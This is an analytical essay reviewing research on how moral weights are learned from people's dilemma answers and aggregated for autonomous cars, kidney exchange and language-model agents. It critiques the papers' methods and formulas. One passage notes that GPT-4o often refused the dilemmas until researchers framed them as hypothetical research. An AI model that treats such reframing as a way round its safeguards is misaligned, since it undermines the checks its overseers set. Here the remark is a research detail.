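### Reading a list of 211 weights

Agrawal and colleagues describe the final model as entirely interpretable and print all 211 of its weights. Many can't be read alone, because a character's weight depends on which other features the model includes. A man has a weight of 0.339, a dog 0.333 and a homeless person 0.208. Most of the preference for humans is in a separate weight of 1.034 for "humans vs. animals" and eight related weights, so the dog's higher weight doesn't mean that the public values dogs above homeless people. In the alternative model with 181 features, a man has a weight of 0.692 and a dog 0.152.

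Editing is harder still. Take a man in the car's path and a woman in the other lane, with no signal. The relevant weights are −0.02 for the difference between the two characters, −0.37 for "male vs. female", −0.35 for "car side on male" and −0.43 for having to swerve. They add up to −1.17, which gives a 24% chance of saving the man. If the two swap places, the chance of saving the woman is 50%. (Moral Machine users chose 19% and 51%.)

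If a regulator deletes the "male vs. female" weight, the chances become 31% for the man and 40% for the woman, whereas an even-handed model would give both 39%. A person could still remove gender altogether, but would have to delete nine weights and equalise seven pairs of characters, such as the male and female doctor, rather than change a single number.

Researchers have since used networks in the same way elsewhere. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes a network trained on 82.8 million moves in a board game and used to find systematic failures in an existing model of how people plan. *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (2025) goes further by using an AI reasoning model to propose changes to the readable model. This would save labour if applied to moral weights, but Agrawal and colleagues wanted a human to choose the features, partly to keep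 out spurious ones.

### Recovering weights from how a car drives

All of these weights come from people's answers. Many driving systems have no moral weights written into them, but an outsider may still want to know how such a system trades safety against other goals. Bontempi (2025), in *Ethics2vec*, infers this from the system's behaviour, assuming that its actions are optimal by its own standards.

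His simplest example is a car that brakes when its score for "pedestrian ahead" exceeds a threshold. With a lower threshold, the car misses fewer pedestrians but stops more often for plastic bags. If the designer chose the threshold that minimises the total expected loss, then

L_FP / L_FN = (dTPR / dFPR) × (P_P / P_N)

L_FP is the loss from a needless stop, and L_FN is the loss from missing a pedestrian. TPR is the share of pedestrians the car brakes for, and FPR is the share of pedestrian-free situations in which it brakes. P_P is the probability that a pedestrian is present, and P_N is the probability that none is.

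As an invented example, suppose 1% of situations involve a pedestrian, and lowering the threshold slightly would raise TPR by 0.1 percentage points and FPR by 0.2. Over 100,000 situations, the car would brake for one more pedestrian and make 198 more needless stops. A designer who considers the benefit and harm of this change equal counts a missed pedestrian as 198 times as bad as a needless stop. Bontempi simulated 20 agents with known loss ratios and reports that the method could reconstruct those ratios.

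He then extends the idea to speed. A simulated car has four hours to travel 250 km, and ten control laws set its speed in different ways depending on its position. For each law, he calculates how much driving slightly faster would raise the probability of an accident and how much it would lower the probability of being late, averaged over the trip. If the law minimises a weighted sum of the two risks, these effects must cancel out:

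w_accident × (rise in accident risk) = w_late × (fall in lateness risk)

Suppose that under one law, an extra 1 km/h raises the accident risk by 0.004 and lowers the lateness risk by 0.001. An accident then has a quarter of the weight of being late. Under a more careful law, the same extra speed might raise the accident risk by 0.0005 and lower the lateness risk by 0.01, so an accident has 20 times the weight of being late. These numbers are also invented, but they follow the pattern Bontempi found, in which the aggressive laws implied a high relative weight on punctuality and the careful ones a high relative weight on avoiding accidents.

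That is reassuring but weak evidence. Nobody built the ten laws from known weights, so the results can't be checked against a right answer, as they could be in the braking test. The printed formula for the ratio of weights also appears to be wrong. It adds up the ratio of the two effects at each time step, when it should divide one total by the other. For a trip of two identical time steps, it would give double the correct ratio.

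Bontempi calls his simulation "very simplistic" and assumes that both risk curves are known. With a real car, someone would have to estimate how accident risk rises with speed, and an estimate twice as steep would halve the car's apparent weight on accidents.

The assumption of optimality is harder to fix with better data. A car that copies human drivers or keeps to a speed limit may not trade off accidents against lateness, but the method still returns a ratio. Bontempi gives the example of a car trained in the Arizona desert and then used in Naples. He argues that a driver there who accepts the car's style implicitly puts a lower weight on human life than its designers did. I think most people would say this driver hasn't noticed the difference or doesn't know how to judge it.

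### Moral profiles of language models

Nobody wrote down the moral weights in language models either. *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) put Moral Machine dilemmas to four models and found that they broadly shared people's preferences for humans over pets and for saving more lives, but tended to be more uncompromising than people. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025) extended this to 52 models. The 75 configurations in Takemoto's January 2026 study range from 0.27 billion to an estimated 1,000 billion parameters.

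Each model answered 10,000 generated dilemmas, or 5,000 if it reasoned at length before answering. The distance from the human profile is the ordinary straight-line distance between the model's nine AMCEs (a) and the human ones (h):

D = √[(a₁ − h₁)² + … + (a₉ − h₉)²]

Distance from the human profile fell with model size S roughly as S^−0.10. At that rate, halving the distance would take a model about 1,000 times as large. Size accounted for only half of the variation (R² = 0.50). Models with extended reasoning were closer to the human profile, especially among the smaller models. Release date made no detectable difference after accounting for size, but 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, leaving little time for a trend to show, and the sizes of the proprietary models are estimates.

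Takemoto acknowledges that nobody has shown what a shorter distance means for the quality of real decisions, and that the human profile mostly reflects Western respondents. The measure also does not show the direction of an error. If two models match people on everything except age, one that ignores age (an AMCE of 0) and one that spares the young almost every time (0.98) are equally far from the human figure of 0.49.

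The human AMCEs are moderate partly because people disagree. A car that always did what the majority preferred would have much more extreme AMCEs than the public, so it would count as badly aligned.

### Training an agent on known weights

No one can check whether the moral weights recovered from an ordinary language model are correct, because there are no original weights to compare them with. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) come closer to a proper test in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on the answers implied by an explicit utility function, then estimated the function's parameters from the resulting agents' behavior.

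They trained one agent to care only about its own payoff. The other's utility function was

u = (1 − κ) × (own payoff, given what others are likely to do) + κ × (own payoff if others acted the same way)

with κ = 0.5. The second term is a simple version of Kant's idea that you should act as you would want everyone to act. Each agent saw 400 worked examples, all from a game in which two players decide in turn whether to cooperate. Lu and colleagues then had the agents play that game and two others, and fitted a broader utility function that also contains β, a dislike of ending up with more than the other player. Neither set of training examples gave β any weight.

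| Agent | κ in training | κ recovered | β in training | β recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o before fine-tuning | – | 0.05 | – | 0.61 |
| Self-interested | 0 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Moral | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.44 |

Training clearly had an effect. The moral agent's κ came out fairly close to its target, but the self-interested agent's κ moved away from zero. Lu and colleagues suggest that κ may be hard to estimate from the games, or that there was too little training data. They call such estimates for GPT-4o "pseudo-true values", which summarise its choices but are not meant to describe its internal computations.

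Lu and colleagues also tested the agents on what they call the Moral Machine, but the questions come from 2016 surveys by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan. In one question, a car can either swerve and kill its single passenger or stay on course and kill ten pedestrians. All three versions of GPT-4o chose swerving as the moral option every time, compared with 74% to 79% of people, so this question couldn't show any effect of the training. GPT-4o's existing safety training may explain the identical answers. The model had often refused to answer until Lu and colleagues told it that the scenarios were hypothetical research.

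In another question, the respondent rode in the car with either a coworker or a family member, and 20 pedestrians were in front of it. The moral agent's willingness to buy a car that saves the most lives was about 66 out of 100 in both cases. The self-interested agent's willingness was 87.5 with a coworker and 20 with a family member.

Lu and colleagues interpret this drop as self-interest responding to higher personal stakes. That doesn't follow from the utility function, which counts only the agent's own payoff and has no term for relatives. The agent is in the car and would die in both versions, so it should want a car that protects its passengers in either case, but its willingness to buy one was 0 with a family member and 1.35 with a coworker. The formula used in training therefore doesn't fully explain these answers.

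Even the average score of 20 is misleading, because the agent was never mildly reluctant. The standard deviation is 40.1, the largest possible for 200 answers between 0 and 100 with that average, so the agent must have answered 100 in 40 sessions and 0 in the other 160.

### Weights that drive a decision and weights that summarise it

If a planner scored its options with the 211 weights in Agrawal and colleagues' readable model, changing one weight could change what the car does. If the neural network did the scoring, the weights would only summarise how it scored the options, and not always accurately. Even after the final round of improvements, the network predicted for one dilemma that 28% of people would kill the group on the left, close to the actual 27%, while the readable model predicted 56%. An investigator who used the readable model to explain the network's choice in that dilemma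 would get it backwards, even though the two models are equally accurate overall.

A summary can still be useful, because a regulator could compute the same profile before and after a software update, or for two manufacturers' cars, and ask why the profiles differ. But correcting the system would take retraining, and results from Lu and colleagues suggest that retraining sets weights imprecisely. Their two agents were trained with κ values 0.5 apart, but the κ values recovered from the agents' behaviour were only 0.23 apart. The recovered β values differed by 0.22, although nobody had tried to change β.

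## A voting system built from 1.3 million people's answers

Each person's answers to dilemmas produce a different set of weights, but a car can act on only one set. Noothigattu and colleagues built a system that averages the weights of 1.3 million people and uses the result to choose between outcomes. They describe this as a vote, although the averaging settles most of the disagreement between people before any voting starts.

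### From comparisons to a choice

The system works in four steps: collect comparisons, learn each voter's weights, average them into one model, and choose among the options at runtime.

The comparisons are 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 Moral Machine users, or about 14 per person. Noothigattu and colleagues describe each outcome by 22 features, plus the total number of characters as a 23rd. Twenty of the 22 count the characters of each type, one records whether the people are passengers or pedestrians, and one records whether they are crossing legally, illegally or without a signal. Most of the weights therefore belong to character types rather than moral dimensions, so there is a weight for a female doctor but none for being female.

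To learn a voter's weights, the system uses the Thurstone-Mosteller model. This assumes that a person's utility for an outcome varies from moment to moment, following a normal distribution centred on the weighted sum of the features, with a variance of ½. The person picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. The difference between two such utilities has a variance of 1, so

P(person prefers x to z) = Φ(β · (x − z))

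where β is the person's list of weights and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the sigmoid in Kim and colleagues' model. If the weighted sums differ by 1, the person picks the better outcome 84% of the time, and if they differ by 2, about 98% of the time. The system looks for the weights that make the voter's actual answers most probable.

Unlike Kim and colleagues, Noothigattu and colleagues learn each person's weights from that person's answers alone. With 14 answers per person and 23 features, some set of weights will usually predict every answer correctly. When they do, doubling those weights makes the answers more probable, so no finite set of weights fits best. Noothigattu and colleagues give no method for keeping the weights finite, but they accept that 14 comparisons may be too few for accurate individual models and mention Kim and colleagues' hierarchy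 as a remedy.

The third step takes the mean of all 1.3 million lists of weights, because a car in an emergency has too little time to consult each voter's model. The mean is also justified mathematically because, for any outcome, it gives a distribution of utility as close as possible to the average of the voters' utilities under Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions.

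At runtime, once technical and legal means have failed, the system scores each outcome with the averaged weights and picks the one with the highest score. Noothigattu and colleagues see this as a modular design, in which engineers could add ethical or legal principles over time and use the public's weights whenever those principles don't settle the choice. The program they built only compares descriptions of outcomes. Nobody has connected it to a car, and it cannot check whether technical and legal means have failed.

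### Why the voting rule makes no difference

With three or more options, sensible voting rules can disagree. For example, plurality elects the option that the most voters rank first, while the Borda count gives points for every position in a ranking. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that such rules agree under their averaged model, so a designer who uses it doesn't have to choose between them.

The averaged weights, together with the random variation in utility, imply a probability for every possible ranking of the options. In the theorem, each probability is the share of an imaginary electorate that holds that ranking. The option with the highest average score then wins or ties for first under any voting rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike, and never harms an option because someone ranks it higher. Plurality, Borda and most other common rules meet these conditions.

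The theorem also covers the Plackett-Luce model, which uses a slightly different random term and is easier to calculate by hand. Suppose options A, B and C have strengths of 3, 2 and 1. An imaginary voter ranks A first with probability 3/6, B with probability 2/6 and C with probability 1/6, then chooses between the remaining two in proportion to their strengths. An electorate of 60 looks like this:

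| Ranking with A above B | Voters | Same ranking with A and B swapped | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 20 | B, A, C | 15 |
| A, C, B | 10 | B, C, A | 5 |
| C, A, B | 6 | C, B, A | 4 |

In every row, more voters put A above B than B above A. Noothigattu and colleagues call this swap-dominance. It follows from giving every option the same amount of random variation, because B can only rank above A if its random draw is higher than A's.

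The proof assumes that some rule elects B but not A, and derives a contradiction. In each row, the surplus voters on the left (5, 5 and 2) swap A and B in their rankings. This only helps B and hurts A, so B must still win and A must still lose. The rows are now 15 and 20, 5 and 10, and 4 and 6, which is the original electorate with A and B exchanged. A rule that treats options alike would now have to elect A, so no such rule can elect B but not A in the original electorate.

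A second theorem concerns stability. Under the Borda count, removing a losing option can change the winner. Noothigattu and colleagues give an example in which half the voters rank five options x, u, v, y, w and the other half rank them y, w, x, u, v. Borda picks x, but if u and v drop out, it picks y. In a vehicle, the presence of two losing paths could therefore change which of the others the car takes. The averaged weights prevent this because the score of one path doesn't depend on which other paths are available.

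These properties are useful, but both theorems assume a hypothetical electorate whose rankings all come from one averaged set of weights plus random variation. In effect, the averaging is the voting rule that matters. The electorate contains no blocs and no minority with values of its own. A real population split into two camps might not show swap-dominance, and different voting rules could then pick different winners. The theorems therefore don't show that every reasonable voting rule would reach the same decision from the views of 1.3 million real people.

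### What the accuracy tests measured

Noothigattu and colleagues first tested the learning step on artificial voters, whose true weights they knew. Each test case had five options with ten features. With 30 comparisons from each of 20 voters, the learned weights led to the same winner as the true weights 84.3% of the time, and with 100 comparisons, 92.4%. With 20 features, which is closer to the real data, accuracy with 30 comparisons fell to 74.6%, and Moral Machine users answered fewer than 15 comparisons each.

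More answers seem to help. In a related project to allocate food donations for 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity, many participants answered as many as 100 comparisons. Noothigattu and colleagues report that the resulting models predicted people's choices with roughly 90% accuracy.

They could not run the same test on the Moral Machine data, because nobody knows what all 1.3 million users would choose in a new case. They tested only the averaging step, by comparing the system's choice with a Borda count over the individual voters' models. In 3,000 test cases, the two agreed 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. Averaging therefore loses little compared with polling the models, but this test did not measure how accurately the models predict people's choices.

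The Borda count can also overrule a majority. In the earlier example of three people whose weights favour swerving by −0.5, −0.5 and +3.0, swerving wins when the weights are averaged. The three models give chances of swerving of 31%, 31% and 99.9%, which average 54%, so swerving wins the Borda count too. The test would record this as a success, although both methods overrule two of the three voters.

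Another limitation is that Noothigattu and colleagues drew the artificial voters' weights from a bell curve around a common centre, so the test population had no distinct minority for the average to override.

### How often the minority gets its way

In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) consider a population with two groups. Everyone within a group has the same weights, and the minority makes up a share α of the population. They examine how often the averaged model sides with the minority when the groups disagree about which outcome is better.

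Suppose there are only two moral dimensions, youth and lawful crossing. Seventy percent of people care only about youth, so their weights are (1, 0), and the other 30% care only about lawful crossing, so their weights are (0, 1). The two lists of weights are at right angles when drawn as arrows.

A choice between two outcomes can also be drawn as an arrow that shows how much the first outcome exceeds the second on each dimension. A group prefers the first outcome if this arrow points within 90 degrees of the group's weights. Rotating the weights rotates the boundary between "prefer" and "reject" by the same angle, and the group changes its answer on choices in the two wedges between the old boundary and the new one. If choices are equally likely to point in any direction, two groups whose weights are φ degrees apart disagree on 2φ/360, or φ/180, of them, which is half when the weights are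 90 degrees apart.

The average always lies between the two groups. Whenever it disagrees with the majority, the minority wins, so

minority's share of disputes = (angle between average and majority) / (angle between the groups)

Here the average is 0.7 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (0, 1) = (0.7, 0.3). Its angle from the majority is arctan(0.3 / 0.7), or 23.2 degrees. The minority is 30% of the population but wins only about 26% of the disputes (23.2 / 90). It wins when the difference in lawfulness is more than 7/3 times the difference in youth.

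Now suppose the minority also wants to spare the old over the young, with weights of (−0.87, 0.5). The angle between the groups is 150 degrees. The average is (0.7 − 0.26, 0.15) = (0.44, 0.15), which is 18.8 degrees from the majority, and 18.8 / 150 is about 12.5%. The same calculation gives the other rows for a 30% minority:

| Angle between the groups | Share of choices in dispute | Angle from majority to average | Disputes the minority wins |
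|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 8.9° | 30% |
| 90° | 50% | 23.2° | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 25.3° | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 18.8° | 12.5% |
| 170° | 94% | 7.3° | 4% |
| 180° | 100% | 0° | 0% |

The minority loses influence as its need for influence grows. Its negative weight on youth cancels part of the majority's positive weight, but the combined weight is still positive, and only its sign matters.

Feffer and colleagues give every group weights of the same overall length. Noothigattu and colleagues average the weights as estimated, and the length of a person's weights partly reflects how consistently that person answers. In the 90-degree case, the minority would win 13% of disputes if its weights were half as long and 45% if they were twice as long. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) also averages people's weights, but avoids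 this effect by scaling them all to the same length first.

The heart-transplant paper also contains the best argument for averaging. If each person's weighted sum measures how good an outcome is for that person, the averaged weights always pick the outcome with the highest average welfare. The minority loses more than its share of disputes, but wins those in which it has much more at stake than the majority. That is a coherent position for a utilitarian, although it requires a common scale for how strongly different people care, and a choice between two pictures doesn't provide one. (Whether majorities have any moral authority over such decisions is a separate dispute.)

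### How far the assumptions hold

Feffer and colleagues say they assumed identical group members only to simplify the analysis, and that the problem persists when people vary within groups. The assumption that choices point equally in all directions seems less realistic, since real features are mostly small whole numbers. If every dispute set one young person crossing illegally against one old person crossing legally, the differences in age and legality would be the same size. The minority in the 90-degree example would then win no disputes, because the majority's 0.7 is more than its 0.3.

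The most important empirical question is probably how much people's weights differ. Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The End Justifies the Mean* for 137 lists of weights learned from Moral Machine data. The average angle between two lists was 20.7 degrees, and the largest was 53.5. Even at the largest angle, the formula decides about 29% of disputes in favor of a 30% minority. With weights this similar, all five aggregation rules they tried gave nearly identical results, and the worst-off voter agreed with about 81% of the pairwise rankings.

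This suggests that averaging does little harm on the dilemmas the Moral Machine posed, although 137 lists can't show the full range of disagreement among 1.3 million people. Weights learned from questions about kidney exchange differed more, with an average angle of 57 degrees. Baharav and colleagues also created a harder case by keeping only the two Moral Machine features on which people disagreed most. Some voters then had exactly opposite weights, and the averaged weights matched only about 0.3% of the worst-off voter's pairwise rankings.

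### Misreporting weights to gain influence

The analysis so far assumes that everyone reports their weights honestly. Feffer and colleagues also treat the process as a game in which each group can report any weight vector of length 1 and wants the average to be as close as possible to its true weights.

In the 90-degree case, if the majority honestly reports (1, 0), the minority can do slightly better by claiming to dislike sparing the young. Reporting (−0.43, 0.90) moves the average to 25.4 degrees from the majority, the furthest any minority report can move it, and raises the minority's share of disputes from 26% to 28%. In general, the minority can pull the average away from the majority's report by at most arcsin(α / (1 − α)).

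The majority has much more power. If the minority honestly reports (0, 1), the majority can report (0.90, −0.43), as if it preferred to spare people who break the law. The average is then

0.7 × (0.90, −0.43) + 0.3 × (0, 1) = (0.63, 0)

which points exactly where the majority wanted. The minority now wins no disputes at all. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always do this, whatever the minority reports.

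The two reports in this example, (0.90, −0.43) and (0, 1), also form a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither group can gain by changing its report alone. In any equilibrium where the groups don't randomise, the majority wins every dispute, because otherwise it would switch to a report that did. Such an equilibrium exists only if the angle between the groups is less than 180° − arcsin(α / (1 − α)). This limit is about 155° for a 30% minority and about 125° for a 45% minority. Beyond it, at least one group can always gain by changing its report, so the weights never settle.

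Strategic reporting would also make individual weights misleading. Anyone reading the majority's reported weights would conclude that most people want cars to favour lawbreakers, when they are indifferent to the law.

It is less clear how likely this is. Moral Machine users answered dilemmas rather than entering weights, and they had little reason to lie because no car depended on their answers. One person among 1.3 million would also have almost no effect on the average. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that groups don't need to coordinate if individuals know the groups' sizes and the direction of the average, but few people would know either. An organised campaign seems more plausible, since it could tell its supporters how to answer. In Noothigattu and colleagues' version, supporters might not need to misstate their values, because answering with perfect consistency could make their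 weight vectors longer.

### Medians, random voters and other rules

Medians are a common defence against manipulation. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each weight separately, and Feffer and colleagues note that no individual can gain by misreporting their weights, although a coordinated group can. However, it does not protect the minority. If 70% of people report (1, 0), the middle value is 1 for youth and 0 for law, so the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest.

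Taking the median on each dimension separately can also produce weights that nobody would accept. Suppose three people each put a weight of 1 on a different dimension and 0 on the other two. The median on every dimension is 0, so the car would have no preferences. The geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to everyone's weights, would give each dimension a weight of one third. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (2021) considers this result more desirable. *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location* (2020) shows that, in two dimensions, moving a report directly away from the geometric median doesn't change the median, so simple exaggeration achieves nothing. Someone can still gain by shifting their report in another direction. When 70% of people agree exactly, the geometric median equals the majority's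 weights, as the coordinate-wise median does.

Picking one person at random and using that person's weights solves both problems in theory. A 30% minority wins 30% of disputes on average, and nobody has a reason to lie, since their report might be the one used. But the result depends on chance and ignores everyone else. Feffer and colleagues cite the objection that this may be unsuitable for "momentous social decisions". A single draw for the whole fleet would let one group win every dispute. A new draw for each crash would mean that two identical cars could treat identical pedestrians differently, and nobody could read the applicable weights beforehand.

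Baharav and colleagues propose a rule, the angular mean, that keeps a single fixed list of weights. It minimises the average squared angle to people's weights, whereas the ordinary average minimises squared distance. For two groups, where α is the minority's share, the angular mean lies exactly α of the way from the majority's weights to the minority's, so a 30% minority wins 30% of disputes whether the groups' weights are 90 or 150 degrees apart. In the youth-and-law example, the weight on law rises from 43% to 51% of the weight on youth, which anyone can read and check.

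Their formal guarantee is that a group with a share α of the population will agree with at least that share of all pairwise rankings, including the undisputed ones. This is weaker than it may sound, because a coin toss would give every group 50%. In the hard case with two features, the angular mean met the standard even though the worst-off of the 137 voters agreed with only about 1.4% of rankings.

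The angular mean is also easier to manipulate. Suppose a 30% minority holds views at 90 degrees to those of an honest majority. If the minority claims to be almost directly opposed to the majority, the angular mean moves about 54 degrees towards the minority. The minority then wins 60% of disputes, compared with at most 28% under the ordinary average.

Another approach replaces the single list with separate models that vote on each case, using a rule that takes earlier results into account. In *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023) trained a model on Moral Machine answers from each of 197 countries and had the models vote on 100 decisions. They chose options that the countries disagreed about, because the countries' preferences were very similar when options were picked at random. A single model trained on an equal number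 of answers from every country made the same choice in 84% of decisions as simple approval voting, in which the option with the most supporters wins. Proportional voting rules spread satisfaction much more evenly between countries. But Chandak and colleagues point out that no proportional rule in their setting can be completely safe from misreporting.

These rules suit a committee that meets every week better than they suit a car. A pedestrian's survival could depend on which countries had lost earlier votes, and a fair share over many decisions means little to someone who dies in one of them. If the system acts only as a last resort, as Noothigattu and colleagues intend, most cars would never make such a decision.

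A veto can protect a minority within a single decision. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) defines a rule that lets a group block an option if the group is large enough and all its members find the option unacceptable. For a group of 30%, every member must also prefer more than 70% of the options to the one they want to block. With ten possible paths, a united minority of 30% could therefore block its two worst, and another rule would be needed to choose among the rest. With only two options, as in the Moral Machine, a group would have to include more than half of the population to block either one.

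## Kidney allocation and the stability of learned weights

Averaging or voting over people's moral weights makes sense only if each person's weights are fairly stable. One session on the Moral Machine can't show whether someone would give the same answers a week later. Researchers have studied this stability more closely in another life-and-death decision, choosing which of two patients should receive the only available kidney.

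### Weights that break ties

Some kidney patients have a friend or relative who is willing to donate but medically incompatible. In a kidney exchange, two or more of these patient-donor pairs swap donors. Algorithms in the United States, the United Kingdom and elsewhere search for the set of swaps that produces the most transplants, but several sets can tie for the most. For example, two pairs might both be able to swap with the same third pair, but only one of them can do so, and either choice produces the same number of transplants.

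Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used survey answers to break such ties. They first asked 100 online workers which attributes a kidney policy morally ought to consider. The most common answers were age (which the instructions had mentioned as an example), health behaviour such as drinking, and general health. They used these attributes to define eight types of patient, and 289 other workers chose one type from each of the 28 possible pairs.

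Freedman and colleagues analysed the choices with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each type a score p such that

P(i chosen over j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

This is the sigmoid from the 2018 model in another form, with log p as the utility. They estimated a separate score for each type, and also calculated the scores from three estimated weights, one per attribute.

| Patient | Separate score | Score from three weights |
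|---|---|---|
| Age 30, light drinker, no cancer | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Age 30, light drinker, cancer in remission | 0.236 | 0.291 |
| Age 30, heavy drinker, no cancer | 0.103 | 0.132 |
| Age 70, light drinker, no cancer | 0.070 | 0.089 |
| Age 30, heavy drinker, cancer in remission | 0.036 | 0.038 |
| Age 70, light drinker, cancer in remission | 0.024 | 0.026 |
| Age 70, heavy drinker, no cancer | 0.011 | 0.012 |
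| Age 70, heavy drinker, cancer in remission | 0.003 | 0.003 |

(The paper's own table appears to list the second set of scores in the wrong order. In the order used here, they are consistent with each other and close to the first set.)

The three moral weights are about 2.4 for being 30 instead of 70, 2.0 for light drinking and 1.2 for having no cancer. A weighted sum of these attributes describes the group's choices well, although three yes-or-no attributes are an easy test.

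The adapted algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then picks the set of that size with the highest total score. In 20 simulations of five years each, the original and adapted algorithms both matched about 62% of pairs. The adapted one matched the top-ranked type of patient nearly twice as often as the lowest-ranked type, and almost all the change affected pairs with hard-to-match blood types. Freedman and colleagues present this as a proof of concept and don't recommend using their weights in a real exchange.

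### Why a preference probability is not a value

The top patient's score is more than four times the second patient's, but Freedman and colleagues point out that this doesn't make saving the first patient more than four times as important. The scores measure how reliably people choose one patient over another. If people choose one patient nine times in ten, the model gives that patient nine times the other's score, whether they think the difference is large or small.

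Suppose two patients are identical except that one would live a month longer after the transplant. Perhaps 99% of people would choose that patient, which gives a score ratio of 99, but hardly any of them would let two patients with the shorter life expectancy die to save the one who would live a month longer.

If the exchange used the scores to trade off numbers of patients, it would save one patient of the top type over four of the second type, because 4 × 0.236 is less than 1. It would also save one top-type patient over about 360 of the bottom type. The survey included no choices between different numbers of patients, so Freedman and colleagues use the scores only to break ties.

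The size of the gaps between scores can matter even when the ranking stays the same. Suppose the algorithm can save either one patient of the top-ranked type and one of the bottom-ranked type, or two of the second-ranked type. The original scores favour the first pair, by 1.003 to 0.472. Freedman and colleagues also tried evenly spaced scores of 1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on, which favour the second pair, by 1.998 to 1.993. In their simulations, however, changing the scores made very little difference, so the results depended almost entirely on the ranking of the types.

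A car couldn't rely on the ranking alone, because its possible paths can endanger different numbers of people with different probabilities. Its weights would have to set how much extra risk to several adults is acceptable to protect one child. Moral Machine answers are somewhat better suited to estimating such weights than the kidney survey, since the number of lives varies between the groups. If a respondent's weights are 1.0 for a life and 0.6 for youth, three children count for 4.8 and five adults for 5.0, so the model predicts a nearly even choice. A researcher can learn how the person trades lives against youth from a near-even choice like this, but not from a lopsided one between one child and one adult.

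A single set of scores also hides disagreement. The adapted algorithm always prefers a light drinker to an otherwise identical heavy drinker, though some participants chose the heavy drinker. Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, instead fits a bell curve of weights to the same survey and draws new weights from it for each pair that joins the exchange. She reports that patients matched this way rank higher, on average, in the sampled preferences. That advantage is partly built in, because she judges the matches by the same sampled preferences that the algorithm uses to choose them. The method also assumes that weights differ between people but stay fixed for each person.

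### Asking the same question again

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested that assumption by asking people to compare kidney patients in ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, six of which appeared in every session with the patients and features in a different order. Three of the six were meant to be easy, and the other three were meant to divide people. The analysis covers 19 participants in a first study and 52 in a second. The second study used more complicated patients and showed each repeated comparison twice per session.

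Almost nobody changed their answers to the easy comparisons. On the comparisons that divided people, participants departed from their own most common answer about 10% to 14% of the time, according to the detailed results (the abstract says 10% to 18%). For the second study, this implies that a person asked the same hard question twice would give different answers nearly one time in five. Only five of the 52 participants were consistent on all six comparisons.

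Haste doesn't seem to be the main cause of the inconsistent answers. Participants took longer over answers that broke with their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds in one case, compared with 9.1 for the usual choice. They also had to confirm every choice, and went back to change it less than 2% of the time. The number of features on which the patients differed didn't explain much either. Participants were more often inconsistent when their estimated weights gave the two patients similar scores, and this similarity was the best predictor of inconsistency.

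Changed answers to close calls are compatible with stable weights, because the weight models already predict them. Under these models, someone with completely fixed weights whose scores for two patients differ by 1.8 should choose the higher-scoring patient 86% of the time, which is about what Boerstler and colleagues observed for hard comparisons.

Boerstler and colleagues looked for changes in the weights themselves by fitting a separate model to each session and comparing the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs, compared with 73.4% for models of different people. Two models of a simulated chooser who always followed one fixed set of rules agreed on 88.6%. More than half of the disagreement between a real person's sessions could therefore come from estimating each model from only 60 answers.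 The rest suggests that many people don't follow one fixed set of rules.

The gap between people's agreement with themselves and their agreement with strangers is small partly because of how Boerstler and colleagues built their models. They used one session per model when comparing a person with themselves, but all of each person's sessions when comparing different people, which made the models in the second comparison more precise.

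A large survey might average out some of the inconsistency. Suppose 60% of people favour patient A, 40% favour patient B, and everyone picks the patient they don't favour 14% of the time. Patient A then gets about 57% of the answers and still wins. But if B's supporters always pick B and A's supporters pick B 30% of the time, A gets only 42%. Surveying more people wouldn't correct this, but asking each person several times could reveal it.

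### A change of mind or noise

When someone's answers change, a designer needs to know whether the person has reconsidered or was just tired. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) studied this in 404 people who each completed three to five sessions. On average, participants answered repeated comparisons inconsistently 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the comparison involved more trade-offs.

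Keswani and colleagues argue that the changes in people's answers aren't just random noise, because they were related to how difficult people found a comparison, how many features they used and how long they took. The link with difficulty doesn't rule out random noise, which also changes answers most often when the choice is close.

Drift in answers over time would be harder to explain as noise, since pure noise should make two answers a minute apart differ as often as two answers a week apart. Models fitted to different sessions agreed less when the sessions were further apart, but the correlation was only −0.12.

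Keswani and colleagues then divided participants by whether their repeated answers and their fitted models were stable. The 147 people who were stable on both measures increasingly relied on the features that mattered most to them. They may have worked out what they cared about, or become tired and taken a shortcut. A designer should probably follow the later answers in the first case and the earlier ones in the second, but the choices look the same in both cases.

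At the other extreme, 153 people were unstable on both measures. Keswani and colleagues say that this group kept using many features and substantially changed how much each one mattered. Someone who answered at random could produce the same pattern, because a model fitted to random answers tends to spread importance across many features, and differently in each session. The reported growth in these shifts over time is also weak evidence, because the measure adds up the changes from one session to the next, so it can never fall.

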